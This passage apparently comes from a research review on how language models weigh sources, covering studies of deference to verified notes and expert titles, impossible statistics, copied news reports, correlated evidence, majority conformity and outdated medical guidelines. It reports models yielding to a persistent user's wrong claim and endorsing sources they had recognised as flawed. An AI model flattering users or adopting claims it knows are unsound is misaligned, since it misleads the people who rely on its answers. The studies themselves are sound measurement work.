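Grok and GPT-5.4 almost never adopted the user's claim but often adopted the source's. The difference was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3.1, and OLMo 2 responded about equally to both. Part of the gap could come from the hedge "pretty sure" or from where the claim appeared in the prompt. But when the researchers kept the claim's wording identical and changed only the description of the speaker, a gap of 20 to 50 points remained in the three models tested this way.

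They also looked for separate causes inside the open models. They compared a model's average internal activity with and without each cue, which gave one pattern for endorsements by sources and another for endorsements by users. They then removed one pattern at a time while the model answered. The table shows the resulting change in the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Pattern removed | When a source endorsed the wrong answer | When a user endorsed it |
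|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source pattern mainly reduced deference to sources, and removing the user pattern mainly reduced deference to users. The separation is only partial. In OLMo 3.1, removing the source pattern reduced deference to users slightly more than removing the user pattern did, and the two patterns are almost identical geometrically. In long conversations, strengthening a pattern learned from source notes made GPT-OSS give in to a persistent user more often, from 39% to 91% of cases. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the patterns share a large part that responds to any endorsement and differ in a smaller part that depends on the speaker.

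The method failed on two other models. In OLMo 2, removing a pattern linked to the model's general role as an assistant had as large an effect as removing the source pattern. In Gemma 4, removing the source pattern barely changed the answers, even though the notes clearly influenced the model.

Removing a closely related pattern lowered Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. The repair looks promising, but Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered model would still accept a correct source, and a model that ignored all sources would get the same score.

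### Does a higher rank have more influence?

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. They varied the person's rank, which in mathematics ran from high-school student to professor, and tested both right and wrong endorsements.

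An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 shows the pattern most clearly. It answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly when there was no endorsement. The table gives the change in its accuracy in percentage points.

| Endorser | Endorsed the right answer | Endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
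| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician influenced the model far more than the students did, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. When the physician was wrong, the model also became more confident in its answers. Oddly, the model became less accurate when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. It may have treated a beginner's support as a reason to choose another answer, but there could be a different explanation.

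Other results are harder to interpret. Several models scored close to chance before anyone endorsed an answer. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in mathematics rose by 11 to 19 percentage points when the endorsement was wrong, so its starting score can't have been a good measure of its ability. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting the model write anything first. Their finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible is therefore weak evidence of how those models behave when they reason before answering.

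The researchers found an internal pattern in the model by comparing answers written in the style of a professor with answers in the style of a high-school student, without using any job titles. They could reduce the model's deference by removing this pattern. This suggests that expert titles and expert prose affect the model in overlapping ways.

### When is it reasonable to trust a label?

It can be reasonable for a model to defer to a verified source or a physician. Reliable sources are often right when a model's memory is wrong, and in these experiments the model had only the label to judge by. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which tests whether models adjust their confidence to new evidence as probability theory recommends, treats a source's credibility as part of the strength of its evidence. Kumar and Chopra also say that the aim shouldn't be to make models ignore outside information.

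The medical results support this reply. With a physician's endorsement, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 92% of the time when the physician was right and 19% of the time when the physician was wrong. If the physician is right with probability r, the model does better with the endorsement when

$$0.924\,r + 0.187\,(1-r) > 0.543$$

This holds whenever r is above about 48%. A physician who passes medical exams should do better than that, so deferring would help this model on average.

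By the earlier rule, a model should follow its memory or the source, whichever is more likely to be right. If a verified source is right 95% of the time, a model that is 90% sure of a different answer should switch, and one that is 99% sure should keep its own. Qwen3.5 seems like it should have been sure that the third colour of Hungary's flag is green, but it followed a note that changed it to blue. But the flip rates don't account for the model's confidence, so they can't distinguish reasonable deference from gullibility.

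The 95% is also generous, because anyone can type "verified". The figure should be the share of claims with that label that are true, including those written by people who want to mislead. If only half were true, the label would be worthless. A model that sees one note with no track record can't estimate that share.

Mammen and colleagues tested both right and wrong endorsements, which answers part of this objection because it shows whether deference helps as well as how often it hurts. A stronger design gives the model evidence that the source is wrong. If the text itself shows that a claim can't be true, the model has a reason to discount it, however authoritative it sounds.

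### Statistics that cannot be right

Pradhan and Goley, who work at Amazon, used this design in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026). They placed six models in invented workplace chats about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign and the spread of a disease. In each chat, four sources gave conflicting estimates, and the model had to produce one number.

In one retention chat, a senior partner guesses that the company keeps 85% of its customers. A bank puts the figure at 82% and another company at 80%, so their average is about 82%. The fourth source, an analyst, says 49%. The researchers presented the analyst's estimate in six ways:

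- a bare claim;
- a suitable method, with no statistics;
- the same method with valid statistics;
- the same method with impossible statistics;
- technical jargon from an unsuitable method, with no statistics;
- the same jargon with statistics.

In the valid version, the analyst has studied 2,400 accounts and reports a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%. Such an interval shows how precisely a sample pins down the true figure. In the impossible version, the interval runs from 48.97% to 49.03%. The usual formula gives a margin of

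$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{2400}} \approx 0.020$$

or about 2 percentage points either way. The analyst claims a margin of 0.03 points, which would require more than ten million accounts.

The impossible figures in the other two chats were harder to spot. The advertising experiment compared two groups of seven regions each. There are 3,432 ways to choose the groups, so the smallest possible p-value (the chance of seeing such a result if the campaign had no effect) is 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. In the disease chat, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between waste-water readings and clinical cases, although the measurements are too imprecise to allow a correlation above about 0.75.

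The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, c is the average of the other sources and a is the analyst's figure. A score of 0 means the model gave the others' average, and 1 means it gave the analyst's figure. If the others average 82, the analyst says 49 and the model answers 60, the score is

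$$\frac{60 - 82}{49 - 82} = \frac{-22}{-33} \approx 0.67$$

The model has moved two-thirds of the way from the others to the analyst. The index doesn't measure accuracy, because the chats have no true answer. A high score can be reasonable, since a careful study of 2,400 accounts is better evidence than a partner's hunch.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a description of a suitable method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's figure. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible statistics instead had about 74% of that extra effect. Unsuitable jargon had hardly more influence than a bare claim, so technical language was not enough by itself to sway the models.

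Wan and colleagues found that references did little to persuade a model. The results may differ because a description of how someone measured a number is evidence about that number, while adding references to a web page may change its argument very little. The models in this study were also about two years newer than the ones Wan and colleagues tested.

### Where the models missed the flaw

The 74% is an average, and the figure varied widely between the chats. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of influence, based on how much the model's estimate moved when that source changed its figure. Four equally influential sources would each have 25%. The table gives the analyst's share, averaged over chats with different amounts of agreement.

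| Model | Retention: method only | Retention: valid statistics | Retention: impossible statistics | Disease: method only | Disease: valid statistics | Disease: impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
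| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |

In the retention chat, where the numbers alone reveal the flaw, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no more credit with the impossible interval than with no statistics. This meets Pradhan and Goley's standard for a rational reader. A stricter reader would lose trust in the analyst, because an impossible figure suggests a serious mistake or an invention. In the disease chat, all six models gave the impossible correlation of 0.97 more influence than the valid one of 0.71. The higher figure looks better to a reader who doesn't ask whether it is possible.

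The researchers also showed the models each claim on its own and asked them to review the statistics. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. None identified the advertising flaw more than 23% of the time, so the models mostly lacked the knowledge to find it. The disease chat therefore gives the best evidence that models can detect a flaw and still not act on it. Opus recognised the impossible correlation in 96% of its reviews, yet the same correlation increased the analyst's influence in the chat.

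In their written reasoning, the models seldom questioned the figure in a chat. Opus questioned the correlation in fewer than 2% of its answers. Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its answers to the retention chat, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one case it wrote that "something seems off" but then gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%, a score of 0.82 to 0.91.

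To test whether the models were merely drawn towards a precise number, Pradhan and Goley asked which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics in 76% to 100% of cases, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim. Much of that increase comes from the method description, but their choices show that the models found the analyst credible.

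Job titles had almost no effect in these chats. Making the partner sound senior changed the average score by less than 0.001, while a suitable method with valid statistics raised it by 0.445. The physician had more influence, which makes sense because a title matters less when there is other evidence. Disclosing a conflict of interest also had little effect, but this test was less convincing. One disclosure added that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier outbreak before the state did, which reads more like a recommendation.

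### Why don't the models check?

Pradhan and Goley suggest that published text does little to teach models to check numbers. Descriptions of method are a useful sign of quality, and the accompanying statistics are almost always consistent, so a model can predict such text well without doing the arithmetic.

They also trained linear probes, as Cheon did, and the results fit this account. In two open models, a probe trained on one kind of chat could distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones in another kind. Probes meant to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones did little better than chance in the chats, although they worked when the claim appeared alone. The success with isolated claims is weaker than it looks, because the researchers also counted a probe as successful if it consistently gave the opposite answer in a new subject.

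Post-training didn't solve the problem in OLMo 3. Over four versions, the model's ability to separate suitable methods from unsuitable ones rose from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index, but the difference in influence between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Does telling the model to check help?

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. A request to check whether the statistics were consistent lowered most models' trust in both valid and invalid figures. The third instruction was a checklist of the kinds of flaws used in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. The table compares scores before and after the checklist when the analyst was the only dissenter.

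| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

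The paper's conclusion that prompting produced blanket scepticism and no selective judgment is too strong. The models that became clearly more suspicious of impossible statistics did also become more suspicious of valid ones, and Sonnet's trust in valid statistics fell a good deal. But the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4's trust fell by 0.22 for impossible figures and only 0.04 for valid ones. These scores also include the advertising chats, where most models couldn't identify the flaw even when shown the claim alone.

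The isolated reviews help explain the general distrust. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to look for statistical problems, all six also criticised every valid claim. A model that finds fault with every source has no basis for preferring the sound ones, so asking it to be more critical mostly makes it rely on the average of the other sources.

The checklist isn't a practical defence, because its author has to know which flaws to expect. A product could instead have the model examine each source on its own first, and require a calculation rather than a general verdict. For the retention claim, the model would calculate the margin for 2,400 accounts and compare it with the reported one. Pradhan and Goley didn't test this approach, but Opus did the calculation unprompted when it reviewed the claim alone.

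## Do models count sources or weigh independent evidence?

Checking sources one at a time doesn't show how much their agreement is worth, because they may all repeat one person's claim.

Suppose three local reporters say the council has voted to close the library. The odds were even beforehand, and each reporter is right 70% of the time. If the reporters worked independently, each report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which gives

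$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

or a probability of about 93% that the library will close. But if two of them copied the third, their reports would have appeared whether or not the third was right. The odds are then only 2.3 to 1, and the probability is 70%.

### When does agreement add evidence?

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result about majority votes in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers and that each voter has the same probability of being right, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% of the time in a group of eleven. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of eleven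 is right 25% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe such results in *Jury Theorems* (2021) as showing that crowds are wise "in suitable circumstances".

Copying can remove the benefit. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time when deciding alone but sometimes copies an opinion leader. When the leader is wrong, a large group can still outvote the leader if the others copy less than about 29% of the time, because each of them is then right more than half the time (0.71 × 0.7 is roughly one half). If they copy more often, the majority of a very large group is right only when the leader is.

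People's opinions can also fail to be independent when they rely on the same faulty evidence, even if nobody copies anyone else. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people interact and what evidence they share.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the same problem for a layperson who has to choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warned against simply counting how many experts are on each side. If a second expert agrees with the first, the agreement multiplies the odds by

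$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})}$$

A disciple who always agrees has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing.

*When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can add weight even when they depend on one another. This is reasonable, because a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. If a doctor checked several colleagues' records before deferring to one of them, a patient learns something about that colleague from the doctor's deference. Estlund similarly argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of an opinion leader does not by itself settle whether votes are independent.

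Dependence also comes in degrees. For k sources whose errors follow a normal distribution and all have the same correlation ρ with one another, a standard result gives the equivalent number of independent sources:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

### Copied news reports

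Copying is common in journalism. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated columns.

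The researchers then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They made up false claims about invented people and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to judge each claim true or false. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
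|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4, 14 billion | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models, and the note that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. But these models were not simply counting reports, because ten copies persuaded them less often than three did (44% of the time for Llama and 50% for phi4). When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims, so different outlet names seem to have mattered more to it than repetition.

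The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims as well as false ones, so its 0% does not show that it could tell them apart. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had only the reports to go on. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini chose it for every claim that came with the note, which is a sensible response to a single unconfirmed report. It still accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, even though three newspapers can reword the same press release.

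Repetition can also outweigh a source's standing. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* normally preferred a government to a social media user, but all of them switched when two users made the same claim in separate tables. They also switched when the researchers repeated one user's table without adding a source. The average preference for the social media claim was nearly as large with repetition alone (30.0) as with two users (33.9). When a single table credited both users, the models preferred the government again, so the second user's support had little effect unless the text appeared twice.

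Software can remove copies before a model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. Without this filter, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were copies and 14% when a language model had reworded them. The filter also reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points.

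Reworded copies are harder to find. A standard text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it linked none of the rewrites by three language models, each of which had rewritten 200 articles. The researchers therefore added a test of whether a later report names any people, places or organisations that the earlier one doesn't. The test recognised most of the language models' rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source. It also can't detect outlets that agree to spread a lie without copying one another.

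*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that reading the reports alone can never fully solve the problem. In the library example, the right probability is 93% if the reporters worked independently and 70% if they copied, but the three articles could be word for word the same in both cases. A rule based only on the articles would give the same answer both times, so it must be wrong at least once. It would also need to include how each reporter learned of the vote, which a search tool could sometimes work out from credit lines and publication times.

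### Weighing reports when the dependence is known

Some current models can do the calculation well once they have that information. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models questions with two possible answers, along with three reports from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly one source's reports depended on each other, so the researchers could compute the exact probability for each case.

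The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the resulting probability when starting from even odds. The last column shows the weight that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the three reports, estimated from its answers.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
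|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

Haiku gave the reports too much weight at every level and treated three exact copies almost like three independent reports. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.01 of the correct weight at both middle levels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability.

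A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies but made its answers worse when they were independent. Opus and Sol also did worse with independent reports, because they followed the instruction almost perfectly and ignored two of the three good reports from each source. Their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. The instruction is safe only if later reports from a source add nothing new.

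These models received the reliability and the correlation as numbers, which no web search provides. The results show that the best models can do the arithmetic, but not that they would notice the dependence on their own.

### Recognising a reliable source and acting on it

Models can recognise which source is more reliable and still not act on it, as some did with impossible statistics. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios about everyday matters, such as where something is or who has it. In one test, two observers disagreed, one of whom had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which account it supported. They then swapped the observers' records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

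The table gives results for five models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All columns except the first show changes in the model's choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of independence, combined test | Effect of independence, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
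| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |

Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified the observer with the better record, but swapping the observers' records changed its choices by 0 points. GPT-6 Sol always switched to the observer with the better record.

These cases have no single right answer, because the scenario doesn't give enough information to tell which observer is correct this time, so 100 points is not a perfect score. But if the observers' records were a fair guide and nothing else favoured either of them, the odds would be seven to one in favour of the one with the better record. A model that had to choose would do best to pick that observer every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

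The recognition scores may overstate how well the models can compare the observers' records. When both observers had a record of seven out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie only 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 4.3%. Qwen stated both records exactly in 36.2% of cases. But choosing between two unequal records doesn't require the exact numbers, so failing to recall them can't explain why Qwen ignored the difference completely.

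Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of independence by varying whether the reports came from separate observations or a single shared one. In the combined test, they also varied the observers' records and the clarity of the evidence. GPT-5.4 responded most to independence, with a change of 70.2 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 55.0. GPT-6 Sol changed by only 0.7 points, probably because the observers' records, which had an effect of 94.3 points on it in the same test, had already decided most of its choices.

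The separate test compared two messengers who passed on the same observation with two who passed on different ones. Independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, so the model can respond to it when other differences don't outweigh it. Repeating a report shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 2.7 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 17.3, but it shifted GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the opposite direction.

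The order of the reports also affected some models' choices, and changing it moved those of the older Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points. When a trusted record settled the question, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol were all right every time, so a test that only includes questions with clear answers would miss these differences.

Better prompts helped some models use what they already recognised. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of exchanging records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the same facts into a ledger made no further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64.4 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still ignored the records, although the rule made it more responsive to independence. The researchers tried these prompts on only three Qwen models, and all the scenarios were fictional.

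### How far does a track record carry over?

Being right about one subject is not always a reason to trust someone on another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested when models treat it as one. In an invented village, one forecaster had correctly predicted the river's level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Each then endorsed explanations for other events there. The explanations for a recurring fever, for example, included conditions in the goat pens and spirits from the burial ground.

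The models rated each claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how many more points a claim received when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. For the last column, Guan asked the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits.

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Spiritual cause, answering as a resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
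| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Five of the six models gave the forecaster with the better record more weight on claims about natural causes, but barely more on claims about spiritual ones. The sixth, Llama, hardly used the record except to judge new forecasts, and gave the better forecaster no more weight even on other claims about the same river.

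The spiritual claims may have started too low, between 0 and 7 points, for any endorsement to help them much. The last column tests this explanation, because the same claims started between 26 and 63 points when the models answered as residents. The better forecaster's endorsement still added little in the two Claude models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, so a low starting point can't fully explain their results. In Qwen, the forecaster's record now counted about as much for spiritual causes as for natural ones. This check used only one answer per prompt and eight pairs of claims, so small differences between models may not mean much.

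Guan does not count the weaker effect on spiritual claims as a mistake, since skill at forecasting a river may be no evidence of knowledge about spirits. It may not be strong evidence of knowledge about fevers either, and a gain of 20 or 30 points for natural causes could be too large.

The forecaster's explanation of the record also mattered. All six models gave the better forecaster less of an advantage on natural causes if the forecaster claimed to get the predictions from a river spirit than if the forecaster had read a marked post in the water. The advantage shrank by about 5 to 18 points, although the record was the same. Haiku and Qwen reduced it about as much when the forecaster credited an intuitive sense of the river, possibly because neither explanation offered a method that anyone could check.

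### Pressure from a majority

In the best-known experiments on conformity, the psychologist Solomon Asch in 1951 asked people to match the lengths of lines after others in the room had all given the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that people made errors in 2.8% of cases when one other person gave the wrong answer, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three, and that larger majorities raised the error rate little further.

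Models show a similar pattern at a larger group size. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked models the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a made-up consensus among other participants. On average, conformity rose as the number of other participants grew to five, then changed little up to ten.

Asch's volunteers could see the lines, so they had little reason to rely on anyone else. A model often has less evidence of its own. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the model reads that seven participants all chose the same option and must reply with a single letter. If seven people each had a 70% chance of being right on a question with two options, and worked independently, their agreement would justify odds of about 376 to 1 in favor of their answer. Even a model that was 99% sure of the other answer should then switch. A high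 rate of conformity is a fault only if the model had reason to think the others were unreliable or had copied one another.

Models can defer more to an expert than to a majority. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models by telling them that either an expert or the majority had chosen a wrong option. Across 220,000 answers, the models scored 41.1% on the paper's measure of deference for the expert and 12.5% for the majority. Authority cues also had a strong effect in other tests, although the exact wording of the two claims could have affected this comparison.

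When the other participants are also language models, their agreement is usually weaker evidence than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten models that judged which of two answers was better. By the earlier formula, ten unanimous judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

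Models may also be unusually likely to accept one another's mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model adopts a wrong answer more often if it already considered that answer plausible. Models that share training data or search results will probably consider many of the same wrong answers plausible, so checking an answer with a closely related model may be a poor way to catch errors.

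### When groups of models talk themselves into an error

Repeated discussion can make a small bias grow. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after receiving another agent's. The 73,080 measurements covered true claims, uncertain claims and popular myths, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

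The standard theory of opinion networks assumes that members move towards an average of the opinions they hear. These language models often went beyond both opinions or moved away from the other agent's. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raised the pair's average confidence by about the same amount whether the claim was true (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) or false (0.25), so its agreement doesn't show that it weighed any evidence.

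If each round raises a group's average confidence by just two percentage points, a group that starts at 30% will reach 90% after 30 rounds without any new evidence. Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents, and groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. This happened in 83% of runs for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Gemma-3-4B. Groups of 12 real agents gave similar results, with final confidence in false claims of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B.

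The choice of model affected final confidence in false claims far more than who talked to whom did. In the real groups, changing the model moved that confidence by up to 0.82, while changing who talked to whom moved it by at most 0.11. Adding agents that never gave up the true answer didn't reliably help. Even when these agents made up 10% of a simulated group, they moved its average by at most 0.15 and mostly prevented agreement.

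The group tests used only two false claims, and the 10,000-agent results come from rules fitted to pairs of agents, not from conversations on that scale. The agents also exchanged confidence levels, so they had little chance to correct one another with arguments or documents. Dhayalkar cautions that much larger commercial models may behave differently. Before using a model in a group, developers could check this by measuring how its confidence in known falsehoods changes when it talks with one other agent.

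## What should a model do when expert opinion is outdated or mistaken?

Expert agreement is usually good evidence, but experts revise their advice, journals withdraw papers, and official bodies sometimes keep a position after the evidence contradicts it. A model that repeats expert opinion can be wrong because it learned an old version of that opinion, or because the current version is mistaken. Researchers have mostly studied outdated opinion, because they can use a later guideline as the correct answer when scoring a model.

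### Medical advice that has changed

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 Cochrane reviews and found 512 questions on which a later review had changed the verdict. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2019 review concluded that they may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against growing resistance to the drugs.

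The researchers asked eight models, without giving them any documents, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, not far from the 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, while Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo 2 did the reverse. The models seem to have known little about these questions, rather than to have held firmly to old answers. In OLMo 2's training data, though, the older reviews were mentioned more often than the newer ones.

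A test with more answer options gives clearer evidence of outdated knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces successive guidelines from the same medical societies and turns 721 changes into multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

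| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answers | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The outdated recommendation made up 84% of GPT-5's wrong answers, compared with the third expected if it had picked them at random. Some of this difference could be because the invented answers were easier to rule out, but old guidelines were clearly the main source of GPT-5's errors. Accuracy also fell gradually for more recent guidelines rather than sharply at the training cutoff, which again suggests that the training data had little coverage of recent changes.

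Search tools didn't reliably fix this. GPT-5's score on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of tools but fell to 76.6% with another. These scores seem to leave out questions without a usable answer, which would explain the higher starting figure. In one failure Guan and colleagues describe, the search returned the right guideline along with pages that conflicted with it.

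The models were worse at identifying when a recommendation had applied. When a question named the year of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of the accuracy on current guidelines. The researchers also asked about each year from 2000 to 2026 separately, to test whether the models could tell when each recommendation held. GPT-5 placed the change in the right year for only 3.6% of guidelines, and for 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. That test looks very strict because tracing one change takes 54 answers. A model with a 98% chance of getting each answer right would get all 54 right only about a third of the time.

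### Recognising a change and applying it

A doctor could avoid some of these problems by giving the model the new guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,709 revisions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current advice. GPT-5 judged whether each answer identified the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

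| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

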